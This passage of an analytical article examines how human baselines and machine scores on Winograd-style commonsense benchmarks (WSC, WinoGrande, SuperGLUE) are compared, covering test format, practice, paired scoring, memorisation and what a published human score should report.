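The 100% human score from SuperGLUE-WSC belongs to a different test, so it doesn't belong in another row. Adding it would put RoBERTa at 80% of the distance and make the error ratio infinite. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* that the older WSC sentences and PDPs went into SuperGLUE-WSC's training and validation sets. The 146 test questions came from fiction books and from new examples by the original WSC authors.

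The true/false format also changes what counts as a mistake. If a passage mentions three men and a reader picks the wrong one as "he", the reader can still answer correctly that "he" doesn't refer to one of the other two. The workers also had to pass a practice test, and their score came from a vote of five.

A fairer comparison uses RoBERTa's own result on SuperGLUE-WSC. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on WinoGrande and then on SuperGLUE-WSC's training questions, and it got 125 of the 146 test questions right, or 85.6%. Always giving the more common answer scores 65.1%, so RoBERTa closed only 59% of the gap between that baseline and the human score. The same kind of model was much further from the human score on this test than on WSC.

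### The same questions

People and machines often answer different numbers of questions from the same test. Declerck and colleagues found this on almost all SuperGLUE tasks. Systems had to answer the whole test set, while people answered 300 of 1,400 questions on one task and 500 of 3,000 on another. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set.

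The best machines outscored people on six of the ten tasks in the comparison. A single system, VEGA v2, led on all six, so the result doesn't depend on picking a different winner for each task. But some of the leads are small, such as on BoolQ, where people scored 89.0% and the best machine scored 92.4%. The human score is based on only 100 questions and its interval runs from about 81% to 94%, so people may have scored lower because they happened to get harder questions.

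Small samples can't explain the machines' largest lead over people, 7.8 points on the reading task MultiRC, because people answered the entire test set. Declerck and colleagues suspect low pay instead, since the pay rate is unknown, and they also found errors in the answer key. They conclude that these results give no real evidence that language models are superhuman, but don't show that people are better either.

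SuperGLUE-WSC is one of the tasks on which people stayed ahead. VEGA v2 scored 98.6%, compared with a human score of 100%.

### The same format

Liu and colleagues wanted to know why machine scores on SuperGLUE-WSC had risen from 64% with BERT to 89% with RoBERTa. RoBERTa was a better model, but its developers had also changed the method used for the task.

In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", the program has to decide whether "he" refers to Jim. The older method evaluated only Jim. The newer one used software to find the other possible nouns, scored both Jim and Kevin, and answered "true" if Jim scored higher. It also reused the part of the model that had learned to predict missing words. Liu and colleagues tested both methods and four intermediate ones, with 60 training runs each. They compared the methods by their 75th-percentile accuracy, which a quarter of the runs exceeded.

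| Model | Older method | Newer method | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 65.4% | 86.5% | 21.1 points |
| BERT | 66.3% | 76.9% | about 10.5 points |

Comparing the candidates accounts for only two to six of the 21 points, and most of the rest comes from changes to the training. The gap between the best systems that each method can produce is also smaller than 21 points. When Liu and colleagues combined the five best RoBERTa models for each method, the older method scored 80% on the test questions and the newer one 86%. The newer method's main advantage seems to be that training fails less often.

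Liu and colleagues regard the gain from adding candidates as irrelevant to the test's purpose, because it doesn't make the model reason better. But a person who has to decide whether "he" is Jim will naturally consider Kevin too, so letting a program do the same arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. The problem arises when someone compares two models that used different methods and credits the whole difference in their scores to the better model.

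The number of options affects people as well. In *HumanVQA*, a study of questions about images, people scored 73.6% on 192 questions when they had two options and 57.8% when they had the original two to five. Most of that drop comes from guessing, since chance is 50% with two options and about 25% with the original set. People covered 47% of the distance from chance to a perfect score with two options and 44% with the original set.

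Viewing conditions affected the human score even after the researchers had matched the questions and options. Across all 960 questions, people scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score but only six beat the second.

Some recent papers still publish human and machine scores from tasks with different formats. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether models can find the right item on a computer screen. People chose between two candidates and were right 96.9% of the time, while models had to point to the correct location, and the best model scored 31–32%. The paper acknowledges this difference. Nobody can tell how much of the 65-point gap is due to format until models choose between the same two candidates.

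WSC and WinoGrande also differ slightly in format, with a pronoun in WSC where WinoGrande has a blank. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that researchers often present WinoGrande problems with pronouns anyway. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that blanks don't make the problems easier for models. It would be easy to check whether the same is true for people.

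### The same amount of practice

RoBERTa had far more practice than any of the people it was compared with. Its accuracy on the WinoGrande test set depended heavily on how many training problems it got:

| Training problems | RoBERTa on WinoGrande |
| --- | --- |
| 160 | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |

RoBERTa scored no better than chance after training on 160 problems, which is more than the SuperGLUE workers were given for practice. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that it would need over 118,000 training problems to match the human score.

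In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that training should teach a model little more than a test's format. They reason that there are too many commonsense facts to learn from a training set, so the model should already know most of them. To see what models knew before this training, the researchers replaced the pronoun in a test sentence with the noun it referred to and hid the special word. For example, the model had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ..."

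RoBERTa scored 73.9% on the WSC sentences that fitted this format and 54.9% on the WinoGrande sentences that fitted it. The format doesn't seem to be the problem, since a RoBERTa model trained on it did slightly better than one trained on the usual format.

The opposing argument is that people have had practice too. An adult has spent decades packing suitcases and working out what other people's pronouns mean. No amount of machine training is obviously equivalent to that, so researchers can't match the two exactly. They can still report a model's score with no examples, with as many examples as people got, and with full training.

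A model may have seen the test itself during training, which is an extreme form of practice. Elazar and colleagues removed both nouns from the WSC sentences, leaving text such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A person who had never seen the original sentence could only guess which noun was right. RoBERTa picked the right noun 60.7% of the time, and it got both versions of this sentence, which is about a trophy, right. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised this famous example from the web.

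### The same scoring rule

Elazar and colleagues propose a stricter scoring rule that gives a point for a schema only if both halves are answered correctly. This lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%.

| RoBERTa's result | Single sentences | Both halves right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WSC | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |

Arithmetic alone explains the ten-point drop on WSC, so the drop need not indicate shallow understanding. A model that gets 89.7% of sentences right, with unrelated mistakes, will get both sentences in a pair right 80.5% of the time. The same calculation gives 51.1% for WinoGrande, and RoBERTa did better than that on pairs.

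The WSC percentages correspond to 244 correct sentences out of 272 and 108 correct pairs out of 136, so the 28 mistakes all fell in different pairs. In each of those pairs, RoBERTa's answer was the same noun both times, as though the special word made no difference. The pairs are designed to reveal this kind of failure, but the result is only weak evidence that RoBERTa generally ignores the special word. Even if the mistakes were unrelated, only one or two pairs would have had both sentences wrong.

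Paired scoring revealed more in the test that hid the special word. RoBERTa got both halves right on 12.5% of the WinoGrande pairs, half the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always picks "large" over "small", whatever the sentence says, will score 50% on single sentences and zero on pairs, so this result suggests that RoBERTa often chose the same word for both halves of a pair.

A machine's score on pairs should be compared with a human score on pairs. The New York organisers never gave one person both halves of a schema, so their data can't provide that human score directly. If people get 92.1% of single sentences right and their mistakes on the two halves are unrelated, they would get 84.8% of pairs right. RoBERTa would then be 5.4 points behind people on pairs, compared with 2.4 on single sentences. The ratio of its error rate to the human error rate would rise only slightly, from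 1.3 to about 1.4.

Paired scoring also leaves out questions that have no twin in the set. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on all 1,267 WinoGrande validation questions, but 71.5% on the 568 that had a twin and about 84% on the rest. Comparing the 71.5% with people's 94.1% on the full set would overstate the gap by about seven points.

### Headroom and conservative baselines

Researchers who publish a human score often have a modest aim. *HumanVQA* could not reproduce the published human scores for two image tests, but it notes that those scores were meant only to show that people could do the tasks. Nangia and Bowman likewise called their GLUE human scores conservative.

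This is a good defence as long as machines score below people. If people can score at least 92% and a machine scores 80%, the gap is at least 12 points, and better testing conditions for people could only widen it. On WinoGrande in 2019, for example, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, which was 14.9 points below the human baseline of 94.0%. Single workers would probably have scored around 87%, still about eight points above RoBERTa.

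A machine that beats a conservative human baseline may still score below careful people, because the baseline is a low estimate of what people can do. The baseline may not actually be conservative if the answers used to calculate it were also used to select the questions. Errors in the answer key make the headroom harder to interpret, because a perfect score may require agreeing with those errors.

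### Scores in 2026

The newest WinoGrande results come from *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns only choices, ratings and probabilities rather than text. It was tested without example questions. The paper's table lists Jev's scores on the public validation sets next to older human scores.

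| Test | Jev, 2026 | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande | 91.4% | 94.1% (vote of three) |
| HellaSwag | 95.5% | 95.7% (vote of five) |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.2% | 88.9% (vote of five, on 100 questions) |

Jev scored slightly below all three human baselines, but each baseline combines several workers' votes. On WinoGrande, Jev would probably beat a typical single worker. Deußer and colleagues ran 37 datasets for less than $10 in total, so a high score on these tests now costs very little.

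Jev may have seen some of the questions before. Its training data aren't public, and Deußer and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had memorised question-answer pairs. WinoGrande's validation answers have been online for years.

An open-weight model in the same study, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 15.1 points lower on WinoGrande, at 76.3%. RoBERTa scored higher in 2019 after its training. But the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning and read its choice directly from its probabilities, so it could well score higher with reasoning on.

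These aren't the strongest models of 2026, whose developers seldom seem to report WinoGrande scores any more. GPT-4 still leads the 21 models listed on LLM Stats, a website that collects published results, with 87.5%. The page's description of the test is even older and gives 79.1% as the best current result. A leaderboard this out of date is a poor guide to whether machines now score higher than people.

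### What human answers can still show

Once models score near or above the human average, the spread of human scores becomes more useful than the average. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test based on a detective game, estimates where each model would rank among people. GPT-4.1 scored barely above the human average of 1.43, while GPT-5 scored 2.11, at about the 98th percentile.

These percentiles assume that human scores follow a normal distribution, which would be a bad assumption for Winograd tests. The New York scores on the PDPs averaged 90.9% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. A normal distribution with those values would put a perfect score at only the 88th percentile, implying that about one person in eight could score above 100%. Counting how many people the machine beat is safer. For example, a machine that scored 90% would have beaten seven of the 19 people.

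Another option is to check whether a model disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does this for the task of identifying a word's dictionary meaning. The best models score about 95% on the full test. On 307 hard items, the study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With fine distinctions between meanings, kappa was 0.600 between experts and 0.551 between experts and models. With broader meanings, it was 0.805 between experts and 0.807 to 0.816 between experts and three models.

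On the broader meanings, the models agreed with the experts as often as the experts agreed with each other. Any further gain in accuracy there might only mean that a model has learned one group's preferences. Winograd test makers could make the same comparison on the questions that people and models miss.

People and models with the same average score can also have very different abilities, because they may get different questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues compared people and models by type of task. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models struggled with counting objects, which people found easy. Across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

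### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* mainly tests whether models are reliable on easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues ran each original task and each variant six times and calculated the chance that four runs drawn at random would all be right. If five of the six were right, for example, the chance is one in three. They then multiplied the chances for the four tasks in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 answers would be right.

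The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but on average they got all 16 answers right on only 85.8% of tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so on 92.4%. If the mistakes had been independent, the average would have been about 60%, so most of the mistakes were repeated failures on the same few tasks.

People weren't tested this way, since they answered only the original tasks, once each. Their 90.8% on single answers could correspond to very different scores under the stricter rule:

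- If all 16 attempts were independent, people would get through them 21% of the time.
- If people always gave the same answer to the same task but made unrelated mistakes on the variants, the figure would be 68%.
- If anyone who solved the original also solved every variant every time, it would be 90.8%.

The true figure is probably in the upper half of this range, since people who understand a simple task can usually repeat it, but they also get bored and make slips. We can't tell from these data whether the best models are more or less reliable than people.

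The single answers allow a better comparison, because neither the people nor the models had a calculator or web search. Of the 18 models, 12 scored above 90.8%. Without the luck in choosing the tasks, new people would probably score around 85%, and 14 of the models would be ahead. The developers had also picked tasks that earlier models failed, which puts the models at a disadvantage. The model scores include the variants, but Kelly and colleagues found those about as hard as the originals.

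### What to publish with a human score

Existing checklists cover little of the information that these comparisons need. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) examined the checklists of two major research venues, ACL and NeurIPS. For studies with human participants, both include items on instructions and pay. Neither checklist has a specific item for 14 of the 22 evaluation problems the paper identified.

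*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, goes further. At a minimum, developers must report how many people took the test, their qualifications, a summary of their scores, the time they were allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also describe recruitment, incentives, uncertainty, differences from the machine's test and the time people actually spent. They must include all of this in the model report itself, even if someone else tested the people.

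Developers don't follow the standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

The list below adapts STREAM to commonsense tests and adds items on how the questions were chosen and who had already seen them. The right-hand column shows what Sakaguchi and colleagues report on each item for WinoGrande's human baseline of 94.0%.

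| What to state | WinoGrande's 94.0% |
| --- | --- |
| Version and number of questions | November 2019 version, 1,767 test questions |
| Selection of questions | 68% passed a check by three workers; a filter then removed about three quarters of the 47,000 it was applied to |
| Number of people | Not reported |
| Recruitment and qualifications | Crowd workers; filters given only for question writers |
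| Overlap with the workers who checked the questions | Not reported |
| Instructions and practice | Not described; the paper links to its crowdsourcing interface |
| Time and permitted help | Not reported |
| Pay | $0.03 per question for checking; not reported for the human test |
| Scoring rule | Majority vote of three |
| Individual accuracy and agreement | Not reported |
| Uncertainty | Not reported; about 1.1 points either way from the number of questions |
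| Differences from the machine's test | RoBERTa answered alone after training on up to 40,938 problems |
| Estimated errors in the answer key | Not reported |

Individual accuracy is the most useful missing figure, because it would show how much of the 94.0% comes from the vote. The team could have calculated it from the answers it had already collected.

STREAM lets developers leave out a human baseline if a task is trivially easy for people, as long as they explain why and offer another point of comparison. That exception makes little sense for a new commonsense test, because the human score is the evidence for the claim that its questions are easy for people.
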